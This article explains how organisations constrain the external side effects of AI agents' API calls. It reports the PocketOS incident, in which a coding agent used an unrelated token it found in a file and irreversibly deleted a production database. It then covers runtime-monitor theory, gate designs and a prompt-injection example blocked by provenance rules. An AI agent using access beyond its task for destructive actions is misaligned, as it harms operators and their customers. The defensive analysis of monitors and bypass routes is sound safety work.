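# Enforcing controls on the side effects of requests to external services and third-party APIs

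## Requests, effects and where the sender's control ends

Controls on the side effects of external requests are the measures an organisation takes so that its software's requests to other organisations' services cause the changes it wants and no others. Such requests are common. Shops charge cards through payment companies, booking systems send confirmations through email services, and small firms keep databases on rented machines. Programs make these requests through an API (application programming interface), a published set of commands that a service accepts from other programs.

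A *request* is a message sent to an external service to make it do something. Its *effect* is the change it causes outside the sender's system, such as a transfer of money, a delivered email or a deleted record. The *provider* is the independent organisation that runs the service. The sender chooses which requests to send, but the provider determines their effects. Suppliers, customers and banks then act on those effects without consulting the sender.

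AI agents have made this arrangement riskier. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses one step after another towards a goal. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes structured text specifying an operation and its details, and ordinary software carries the operation out. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. The paper treats the tool call as the point where model text becomes action, and counts an external effect as committed once the request is sent to the outside service. After that, the sender can keep records and try to compensate for the effect, but it can no longer roll it back by itself.

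### The deletion of PocketOS's data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS and Railway have both published accounts, and the accounts agree on the API call that deleted the database. The evidence for what happened at PocketOS before the call is mostly the word of its founder, Jer Crane.

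According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. This required an API token, a secret string that a program sends with a request to prove that it may act for an account. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea that it could also delete volumes. When he later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model generates afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the earlier call, so the reason for the deletion remains uncertain.

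In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent sent a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and a valid token. The API carried it out, as it would have carried out the same command from an automated deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the account. The deletion ran immediately, with no option to undo it, whereas the same action in Railway's web dashboard started a 48-hour wait during which the customer could cancel. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

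Railway's system had not malfunctioned. The company had warned in its developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. The customer did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

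Crane had good reason to think his backups were gone too, because Railway's *Backups* documentation states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy. He writes that on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and that he spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

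The data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps its own off-site disaster copies, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, says he confirmed it on the Monday.

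Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) then announced a change to the command, so that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the company also delays deleting the backups and will make the reach of each token clearer. The two sides still disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token amounts to full access, while Abdelwahab pointed to narrower ones that work in a single workspace or project. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens restrict where a program may act but not what it may do there. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its production environment, a token confined to that environment might still have been enough to delete the production volume. In August 2026 a customer, dimau, asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*) and learned that none existed, although Railway does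 offer viewer-level access to outside applications that a user logs in to.

The new waiting period has also caused confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, reported sending `volumeDelete` in August and receiving the reply `"volumeDelete": true`. The volume was still on the list, so meirelon concluded that the command had failed. Repeating it several times gave the same result. Railway had queued the volume for deletion after the first request, so meirelon misjudged the effect despite seeing both the request and the reply.

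### One payment, from proposal to supplier

In one hypothetical example, a firm's AI agent pays about 40 supplier invoices a day through a payment provider's API, averaging €500 each and totalling about €20,000. The agent also emails each supplier a notice of payment. The example assumes that the provider accepts cancellations until it hands a payment to the bank, and that afterwards the firm depends on the banks' rules and the supplier's goodwill to reverse it. Real payment services vary on both points.

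The agent reads an invoice and proposes a payment, specifying an amount, an account and an invoice number. Nothing outside the firm has changed yet. The proposal goes to the *gate*, a component that every outgoing request must pass through and that can allow, block, change or hold the request. The gate gives the firm full control over the payment if nothing can bypass it, within formal limits on which rules anyone can enforce in advance. At PocketOS, a usable token in a file let anyone or anything holding it write to Railway directly, bypassing any gate the company might have built.

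After a firm sends a request, a reply normally arrives within moments, but sometimes the connection breaks and no reply comes. The request may never have arrived, the provider may have received and rejected it, or the provider may have paid the supplier and the confirmation got lost on the way back. This is an *unknown outcome*, the state in which the sender cannot tell whether a request took effect. In its *Public API* documentation, Railway advises developers to repeat a command that changes something only if no response came, and warns them not to assume that it will run exactly once. That is reasonable advice for deleting a volume, since a second deletion has little further effect, but repeating a €500 payment could pay the supplier twice.

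Once the provider has the request, the firm can only ask the provider to change or cancel it. The firm may rely on the provider's *interface guarantees*, which are promises about how a call behaves, such as ignoring repeats or allowing cancellation. The table traces the payment to the end.

| Where the payment is | Who can prevent the effect | Who can observe what happens | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
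| Proposal | The firm | The firm | Nothing to reverse yet |
| Gate | The firm, if no route avoids the gate | The firm | Nothing to reverse yet |
| Network | Nobody can count on doing so | The firm knows that it sent the request, not whether it arrived | Nothing to reverse yet |
| Provider | The provider; the firm by asking it to cancel | The provider; the firm through the provider's replies | The provider, while it still holds the payment |
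| Bank | The banks, under their own rules | The banks; the firm through its statement | The banks, under their own rules |
| Supplier | Nobody | The supplier; the firm if it asks | The supplier, by paying the money back |

The email takes a shorter route to the supplier's inbox. Once the supplier has read it, neither the firm nor its email provider can take back the information, and the supplier may ship goods because of it. If the agent sends the email before the payment goes through, the firm may announce a payment that never happens.

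### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is *reversible* if a later request can completely restore the earlier state. It is *compensable* if a later action, such as a refund, can offset its effect at a known and acceptable cost. Such a *compensation* does not change the fact that the effect occurred. An action is *irreversible* if no later request can cancel its effect.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with an agent that books a holiday. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the confirmation email. Even the refundable hold is visible to the airline before the agent withdraws it. Payments are harder to classify. The paper lists transfers as irreversible, yet treats payment APIs that accept an idempotency key much like reversible actions. An *idempotency key* is an identifier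 sent with a request so that the provider carries it out only once, even if the request is repeated. The key prevents duplicate payments but can't recover a single payment sent to the wrong account, so grouping these APIs with reversible actions seems too lenient.

Whether a side effect can be undone depends largely on who controls the thing that changed. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed safety design for agents, promises rollback only within the system's own domain and concedes that calls to third parties and sent emails may not be reversible. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the reason: the agent does not own the effects it has caused in the world. Of the 435 works the survey examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as something to insure, includes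 the same idea in its definition of an external side effect. An action has such an effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of what happens next to some designated outside state, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, and the agent cannot undo the change alone within agreed limits of time and cost.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration, and the PocketOS case shows why each matters. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Railway had, though Crane did not know it. Second, the party that acted must be able to write that state back without another person's help. PocketOS could not, because only Railway's staff could reach the copies. Third, no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. This requirement also failed, because by Saturday morning rental firms were already doing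 emergency work around the missing bookings. On the paper's five-step scale, which runs from no effect to irreversible, the deletion belongs one step below irreversible, among actions whose recovery needs a human or an outside process. Railway's 48-hour window now puts the same command lower on the scale, at least until an outsider acts on the loss.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) classifies side effects by whether money can make up for them. An action is compensable if agreed evidence can measure the loss and collateral posted beforehand can cover it. The scheme excludes leaks and irreversible transfers on the ground that nobody can credibly recover the loss or measure it in advance. That seems right for leaks but too strict for a misdirected payment of €500, since the firm knows the exact amount even if the recipient keeps it.

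Such labels are judgements, and people make them differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools that had any effect, they classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi re-rated a selection with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences depended on whether the reviewer assumed that an outsider would notice the change.

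### Four strengths of control

A control can be *enforced*, *bounded*, *attested* or *detected*, and each kind holds only on certain assumptions.

An enforced control makes a forbidden request impossible to send. If the gate blocks payments to any account not on the firm's list of approved suppliers, the agent cannot pay anyone else, whatever the model outputs. This holds as long as every request passes through the gate and the list is correct. An instruction in the model's prompt is not an enforced control. Crane says his project's rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and he concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

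With a bounded control, the unwanted effect can still happen, but the sender has limited its size beforehand. Suppose the firm keeps no more than €25,000 with the payment provider and the provider allows no overdraft. The firm can then lose at most €25,000 in payments in a day, even if both the agent and the gate fail, though it relies on the provider to refuse payments beyond the balance. PocketOS could have limited its loss to at most a day's bookings by keeping a daily copy of the database at a different company.

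With an attested control, the sender has a *receipt*, which is the provider's statement about what it received or did. A signed receipt for €500 lets the firm prove later that the provider made that statement and that nobody has altered it. The firm still has to trust the provider about whether the money reached the supplier. Railway's reply of `true` to meirelon was an unsigned statement of this general kind, and it misled its reader even though it was accurate.

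A detected control compares the sender's records with an independent record of the effects after the fact. For example, the firm checks its bank statement each morning and finds that it paid one invoice twice. The check doesn't prevent the error, and its usefulness depends on whether someone can still act when the error is found. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. That was already too late to cancel it under the rule then in force, but the current rule would have left him almost two days to do so.

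## Which rules can be enforced before a request is sent

A gate can reliably block payments to accounts outside an approved list, but it can't guarantee that a bank will confirm a payment the gate lets through. These two rules differ in form, and since 2000 computer scientists have worked out which forms of rule one program can enforce on another by checking each action before it happens.

### Traces, safety properties and bad prefixes

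A *trace* is a sequence of actions in the order they happen. A short trace for the invoice firm would be: request €500 for supplier K, email supplier K, request €700 for supplier L. A rule divides all possible traces into permitted and forbidden ones. A *prefix* is the part of a trace from its beginning up to some point. A prefix is *bad* if the trace will break the rule however it continues.

If a trace breaks the rule "never pay an account that is not on the approved list", nothing the agent does later can make the trace comply, so the prefix ending in the forbidden payment is a bad prefix. A rule is a *safety property* if every forbidden trace has a bad prefix, meaning that each violation happens at a definite point and is final. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve danger, so "send no emails on Tuesdays" is also a safety property.

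A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "A confirmation eventually follows every payment" is a liveness property, since a payment that has gone 100 days without a confirmation may still get one on day 101. It is not a safety property, because a trace in which the confirmation never comes breaks the rule even though no finite prefix is bad.

Rules also differ in how much information a gate needs to check them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four classes. One class needs only the current call, as with the approved list. Another depends on data from earlier in the trace, such as whether the payee's account appeared in a trusted document. A third limits how long ago the earlier event may have happened. The last concerns the meaning of free text, which structural checks can't assess, so the gate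 has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about past steps, and Schneider derived three constraints from this. It must judge each execution by itself, without comparing it to others. It must stop an execution that breaks the rule even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might end before reaching that step. And it must reject every forbidden execution after a finite time. These constraints mean that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

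The first constraint means that a monitor cannot enforce an exact ban on leaks. Whether an agent's emails reveal the firm's bank balance depends on whether the agent would have written different emails with a different balance, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a cruder rule that prevents the leak, such as "send no email after reading the balance". Schneider gives a similar example, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, where it stops any attempt to send. This works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system.

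Even some safety properties cannot be enforced. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource has bad prefixes, because once a wait exceeds 60 seconds, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But a monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were 60 program steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before it exceeded the limit.

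Halting can't produce a wanted action either. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor prevents a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service. The seller can still do nothing, leaving the customer with neither the money nor the service.

### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends the monitor so that, besides halting a program, it can drop a single action (suppression) or add one of its own (insertion). An *edit automaton* can do both. The paper requires a monitor to be *sound* (every trace it lets out obeys the rule) and *transparent* (it preserves the behaviour of a program that already obeys the rule). Without transparency, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by letting nothing through.

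Which rules a monitor can enforce depends on whether it may delay actions. If it must pass on each acceptable action before looking at the next, and the program may attempt any sequence, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. If it may delay actions, it can enforce any rule on finite traces by holding them back until the held sequence satisfies the rule, then releasing them. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The automaton withholds the taking until the payment arrives, then releases both together. If the customer takes apples and does something else before paying, the automaton aborts the deal.

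Outside services often make it impossible to hold an action back until a later event permits it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a warning from Ligatti's group that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it after all. The invoice agent has the same problem if "confirmation" means the provider's message that it has paid, because a payment held at the gate never reaches the provider and the confirmation that would release it never comes. Holding an action back works when the awaited event does not depend on that action, as with a manager's approval. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's outgoing actions and may release them later. Its guarantees therefore apply to the order in which it releases the actions, which can differ from the order in which the agent proposed them.

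A monitor also can't insert an action if it lacks the data or secret keys that the action requires. The firm's gate can send a standard email notice by itself, but it can't produce a genuine bank confirmation.

Ligatti and colleagues also found that knowledge about the program makes more rules enforceable. Suppose a program must close every resource before it exits. A monitor that can only halt the program can't normally enforce this, because opening a resource breaks the rule until the program closes it. But if programmers have already put a closing command at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program open resources, since they will be closed before it exits.

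### Actions that a gate can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates *controllable* actions, which a monitor can prevent, from *only observable* ones, which it can observe but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable, and so are failures, since a monitor that could prevent a failure would do so.

A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure by blocking logins until enough clock ticks have passed. It can't transparently enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A transparent monitor doesn't interfere with behavior that obeys the rule. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the rule still holds because the delivery may yet come, so the monitor has to let execution continue. If a fourth tick comes before the delivery, the rule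 is broken, and no monitor can block a tick. Blocking the request at the start wouldn't be transparent, because the monitor would also block requests whose deliveries would have arrived on time.

Let *U* be the set of traces that can actually occur and *P* the set that the rule permits. Provided that an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in *U*, Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce *P* exactly when three conditions hold:

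1. Every trace in *U* that breaks the rule has a bad prefix that does not end in an only observable action.
2. An algorithm can decide whether any given finite history is the beginning of a permitted trace in *U*.
3. The rule permits the empty trace, so the system complies before it has done anything.

The first condition implies that an action the monitor can't stop must never turn a permitted history into a violation. If one could, the monitor would have to either allow the history and be unable to prevent the violation, or cut the history short and interfere with a program that had complied so far and might have continued to comply.

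Suppose the invoice firm wants less than €25,000 to leave its account each day, including fees that the payment provider deducts on its own. If the firm has paid out €24,900 and the provider then deducts a €150 fee, the total is €25,050, which breaks the rule. The gate may detect the deduction but can't block it, so it can't enforce this rule as written. If a finite-state machine can express a rule, software can check whether the rule is enforceable, although the check may be slow for large rules.

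The same distinction appears in recent work on agents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that receiving events from a remote agent gives a monitor no control over what happens inside that agent. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses relevant outside events that the monitor might not see in time by requiring them to reach the gate before it admits the next action. For example, the gate checks whether a release freeze is in force before allowing a software release. The invoice firm would need the same arrangement if its purchasing department could put a supplier on hold. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the policy covers only which of its own actions the system may authorise, so no outside event can violate it. However, obeying the policy does not guarantee any particular state of the world.

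### Actions that a gate can cause, suppress, both or neither

"Controllable" covers both blocking an action and producing one, but a gate that can block an action can't always produce it. Khoury and Hallé therefore use four classes, which the table applies to the invoice firm.

| | The gate can block it | The gate cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate can cause it** | A standard email notice to a supplier | An extra delay before a request |
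| **The gate cannot cause it** | A payment that the agent draws up from an invoice | A clock tick, a provider's fee, a credit to a supplier's account |

Khoury and Hallé class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not cause. A gate that fills in a fixed template can both block an email and send one, so an action's class depends on how the firm has built its system. Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more power over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the rule that permits everything.

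*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) applies these distinctions to the EU's data protection law. In its model, an application can ask an enforcer for permission before it uses personal data, which makes data use suppressible. The enforcer can also order the application to erase data, which makes erasure causable. One example rule allows an application to use a person's data for a purpose only if that person has already consented to that purpose. The enforcer can't cause consent, but it can enforce the rule by blocking any use without earlier consent.

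Hublet and colleagues also examined Article 7(1) of the GDPR, under which an organisation that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. An existing formal version of the article applied this duty only when consent and processing happened at the same moment, so they changed it to cover consent given earlier. A software tool confirmed that an enforcer can guarantee the corrected rule by blocking processing whenever the organisation can't demonstrate consent. This guarantee holds only if the application reports, causes and suppresses events exactly as the model assumes.

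*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of a problem caused by an incomplete record. A user tells an agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", and the agent tries to send a marketing email. The monitor finds no consent in its trace and blocks the email. If the user did consent through another channel, the monitor has blocked a lawful email even though it enforced its rule correctly.

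### Ray's theorem and the payment that cannot be taken back

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends these results to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. A gate receives the history of committed effects, the proposed action, and yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. It allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. It must decide before the action takes effect, and it can't undo an action it has allowed. The gate must be sound and also transparent at every step, which means it may never block or alter an action in a compliant trace.

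In Theorem 1, Ray proves that, for any rule that permits at least one trace, such a gate can enforce the rule if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate's checking language must be able to recognise every prefix that is not bad. The language in the theorem can remember a limited number of values and keep a separate counter for each recipient, which is enough to enforce a daily limit per supplier if a trusted clock supplies the date. For a gate that can run any algorithm, the second condition is that some algorithm can tell whether a prefix is bad.

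One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recogniser alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves the matching property for an actual system, that a trace which complied before an allowed tool call still complies after it. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), criticises current runtime monitors for giving only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. That limitation matters for goals such as finishing a task, but a reliable one-step guarantee is enough for a safety property, because a trace that starts out compliant and stays so at each step never breaks the rule.

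Conversely, suppose that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes is also the beginning of a permitted trace. At every step, the gate receives the same input as it would in a permitted trace, so transparency requires it to allow the next action. It therefore allows the whole forbidden trace and isn't sound. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor substituting actions helps.

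Proposition 1 uses as an example the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow and the trace would then comply. If no confirmation follows, the gate can't undo the payment. Blocking every payment would be sound, but it would also stop payments that would have been confirmed. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having gone out. Ray concludes that gates of this type enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata.

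The theorem assumes that the answers to the gate's questions are correct, but a language model that judges whether an email contains personal data will sometimes be wrong. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) sets out a similar limit for monitors that can only allow or block, subject to two conditions that must be proved for each monitor. The paper adds that the relevant behaviour must be observable. A gate cannot observe an agent's intent, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "never pay with intent to defraud".

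### Three rules for the invoice agent

The rule "requested payments stay under €25,000 a day" is enforceable because only a payment request can break it, and the gate can block that request. Midnight only resets the total. On an ordinary day, when requested payments total €20,000, the gate would allow nine more payments of €500 and block the tenth, which would bring the total to €25,000. The gate must handle proposals one at a time, as *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* requires. If the total is €24,400 and two agents each propose a €500 payment, a gate that checks both against that total will allow both, bringing the day's requests to €25,400.

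"No supplier receives two credits for one invoice" is also a safety property, since a second credit violates it irreversibly. But the provider and the banks make the credits. The history is permitted after one request and one credit, and a second credit for the same request would then violate the rule without giving the gate anything to block. The rule therefore fails the condition of Basin and colleagues, unless something excludes such traces from the set *U*.

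Under Ray's proposition, the gate cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation follows every payment." Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the violation then happens when the deadline passes, as in the delivery example, and the gate has no request to block. The gate can enforce a related limit by refusing new payments while 40 earlier ones are unconfirmed. At the average amount, unconfirmed payments then total at most about €20,000, although any of them may stay unconfirmed forever. If the firm only wants a notice to go to the supplier, the gate can send the email itself, but this still depends on the gate continuing to run and the email provider accepting the message.

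### Turning a rule about effects into a rule about requests

Firms mostly care about effects, while a gate controls requests. To connect the two, the firm can start with the rule it wants about effects, *P*, and look for a rule about requests, *Q*, and an assumption about the provider, *A*. The gate must be able to enforce *Q* by itself, and every trace that satisfies both *A* and *Q* must also satisfy *P*:

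*A* and *Q* together imply *P*.

The assumption serves the same purpose as the set *U* in Basin and colleagues' theorem, because it excludes traces that the provider could produce but has promised not to. The table gives three translations.

| Rule about effects (*P*) | Rule about requests (*Q*) | Assumption (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier receives two credits for one invoice | The gate sends at most one payment request per invoice | The provider makes at most one credit per request and none without a request, and nobody pays the invoice by another route |
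| Less than €25,000 leaves the account each day, fees included | Requests total less than €24,800 a day | The provider debits each request at most once, on the same day and for the exact amount, and charges at most €200 a day in fees |
| A confirmation follows every payment within a day | The gate sends payments only through this provider | The provider confirms every payment within a day |

Under *A*, an invoice receives no more credits than there are requests for it, and under *Q*, there is at most one request, so no invoice is credited twice. In the confirmation example, the guarantee depends almost entirely on *A*, since *Q* only determines which provider is used. Writing down the three parts shows the firm how much of its guarantee depends on its own gate and how much on someone else's promise.

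If *A* is false, *Q* may still hold while *P* fails. Suppose the agent also works at weekends and the provider debits Saturday's and Sunday's payments on Monday. The firm requests €20,000 on each of the three days, well within *Q*, and €60,000 leaves the account on Monday. Or suppose the provider executes a single request twice. The supplier receives €1,000 for a €500 invoice, and the gate's records show one correct request. The gate cannot detect either failure without information about the effects.

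An assumption can also hold for one route to an operation but not another. Railway's 48-hour wait, for example, at first covered only the dashboard. A company that tested the wait there and then let an agent use the API would have relied on a protection that the API did not have.

Some assumptions are about the firm's own data. The gate can count requests per invoice only if it can match requests for the same invoice. If the agent reads one scan as "INV-0117" and another as "INV 117", the gate may treat them as separate invoices and allow both payments.

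### What a stricter rule costs

The firm can rely on a weaker assumption if it makes *Q* stricter, up to the extreme where the gate blocks every request. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stronger rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it, but may forbid harmless executions.

If the provider's fees might reach €1,000 a day instead of €200, for example, the firm would have to keep the day's requests under €24,000. This limit would block no payments on an ordinary day, when requests total €20,000. At month-end, with €24,500 of invoices due, the gate would hold back at least two average payments that would have been safe to send if the fees turned out to be small.

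To guard against misread invoice numbers, the firm could block any payment that matches the supplier and amount of another payment made in the previous 30 days. That would prevent a second payment when invoice 117 is read two different ways. But it would also block legitimate payments. If a cleaning company bills €500 every week, the gate would allow the first payment and block the next four.

Allowing only one request per invoice can also delay payment. If one request in 200 gets no reply, a business making 40 payments a day will have one unanswered request about every five days. If that request never arrived, the supplier goes unpaid until someone investigates, because *Q* forbids a second attempt.

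Blocking requests can raise or lower an agent's task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which gates with fixed rules raised it, because they stopped actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate that relied on a small language model's judgement blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from about 25% to 18%. The effect depends largely on what the gate blocks. Stopping a second payment of invoice 117 saves the firm from having to recover €500, but stopping the cleaner's second weekly bill means someone has to pay it by hand.

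## How outgoing requests are intercepted and checked

A gate can't use the agent's proposal alone to block a second payment of invoice 117 while allowing the cleaner's weekly bill. It also needs data showing which payments went out earlier, whether two invoice numbers refer to the same bill, and where the account number came from.

### One payment through the gate

Suppose the agent has read an invoice from supplier K and proposes to pay it. The gate handles the proposal in six steps.

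1. The software that runs the agent passes the tool call to the gate instead of executing it.
2. The gate rewrites the call in a standard form, with the amount in cents and the invoice number without punctuation or leading zeros. "INV-0117" and "INV 117" both become "INV117".
3. The gate attaches context: which agent and user the call comes from, how much the firm has requested today, whether purchasing has put the supplier on hold, and whether the account number came from the firm's supplier list or from the invoice.
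4. The gate evaluates its rules against the call and the context.
5. The gate allows, blocks or changes the call, or holds it until a person approves it.
6. The gate builds the outgoing request from the standard form, adds the API key and sends it.

The last step should not reuse the agent's original text, because if that text has two amount fields, the gate might check one while the provider pays the amount in the other.

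*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, applies the standard form at a lower level by intercepting system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file or start a process. It puts network requests into the same format, and a language model judges whether each call or request is necessary and safe. The system can block one harmful operation inside a tool and let the rest of the tool run. It also stores each decision and reuses it when the same request recurs during the run. This saves time when an agent reads the same file twice, but it would be dangerous for payments, because the system would allow a duplicate payment that looks identical to one it had already allowed.

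### Tool calls, network traffic and the API key

A gate can check tool calls, network traffic or both. Rules about amounts or invoices are easy to write for tool calls, which have named fields. They are harder to write for network traffic, because the data is usually encrypted and a payment may go to the same address as a harmless balance enquiry. But as *Kairos* points out, a tool-call gate receives only the actions that the agent declares. If a tool called `make_report` contains code that also sends an email, the gate checks the report and misses the email.

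*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares three ways to close this gap. Developers can wrap each tool in a check, which fails for any tool they forget. They can scan the code for unwrapped calls, but this misses indirect calls and calls inside third-party packages. Or they can have the operating system refuse every network connection except the one to the gate. This covers all network traffic, whatever the code does, but not shared files or memory. The invoice firm would do best to combine tool-call checks, which can take into account what an action means, with network confinement, which also covers requests that bypass those checks.

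The gate should also be the only component that holds the payment provider's API key. The provider will then reject any request that bypasses the gate, because it lacks a valid key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks this as the strongest protection against bypass, ahead of a network that allows outbound traffic only through the gate. In its design, the agent writes a placeholder where the key belongs, and the gate substitutes the real key only after authorising the call. At PocketOS, the file that the agent read would then have contained no usable token.

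*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in healthcare, where a small proxy beside each agent adds the keys and limits destinations, request rates and message sizes. An earlier audit of the same agents found keys in shell settings, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) explains that keys spread in this way because anything that enters a model's context can end up in conversation histories, execution logs and messages to other agents.

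Moving the key doesn't make the requests themselves safe, because an attacker who controls the agent can still get the gate to use the key for any request that satisfies the rules.

### A written rule about where data came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate whose rules can refer to everything that influenced an action. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as events, along with the earlier events each one may depend on. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language in which the conclusion on the left of a rule holds when all the conditions on the right hold.

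Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the firm's list of supplier bank accounts to an outside address. This attack is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in content that an agent reads. Rules in FORGE's style could stop the email:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Sensitive(e) :- BankData(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Sensitive(d).
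Deny(a)      :- ExternalEmail(a), Tainted(a), Sensitive(a).
```

The first two lines label an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on something tainted. The next two do the same for bank data. The last line blocks an outside email that has both labels.

When the agent tries to send the email, the gate has information about four events: the invoice text (event 1), the account list (event 2), the message the model wrote after reading both (event 3), and the email (event 4).

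```
UntrustedInput(1).   BankData(2).
DependsOn(3, 1).     DependsOn(3, 2).
DependsOn(4, 3).     ExternalEmail(4).
```

Event 1 is tainted because it is untrusted input. Event 3 depends on event 1, and event 4 depends on event 3, so both are tainted too. The label for bank data passes from event 2 to event 4 in the same way. All three conditions of the last rule now hold for event 4, so the gate derives `Deny(4)` and blocks the email, even if no one identified the hidden sentence as an attack.

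An ordinary payment notice also contains data from an untrusted invoice, but it passes because it doesn't depend on bank data. Without the third condition, the rule would block all 40 notices a day. Even with it, the rule can block too much, because FORGE treats each message from a model as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. Once the agent has read the account list and one invoice, the gate would block every later notice in that conversation. The firm could avoid this by starting a new conversation for each invoice and letting the payment tool look up account numbers without showing them to the model.

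Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The agent used GPT-4o and, in all three settings below, also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Rules in the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
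| Check whether the user asked for this effect and where its target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking each action's own details nearly doubled the number of completed tasks and let only slightly more attacks through. The completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with no gate. Speed was less of a problem, since the median decision took under a millisecond in a separate customer-service test.

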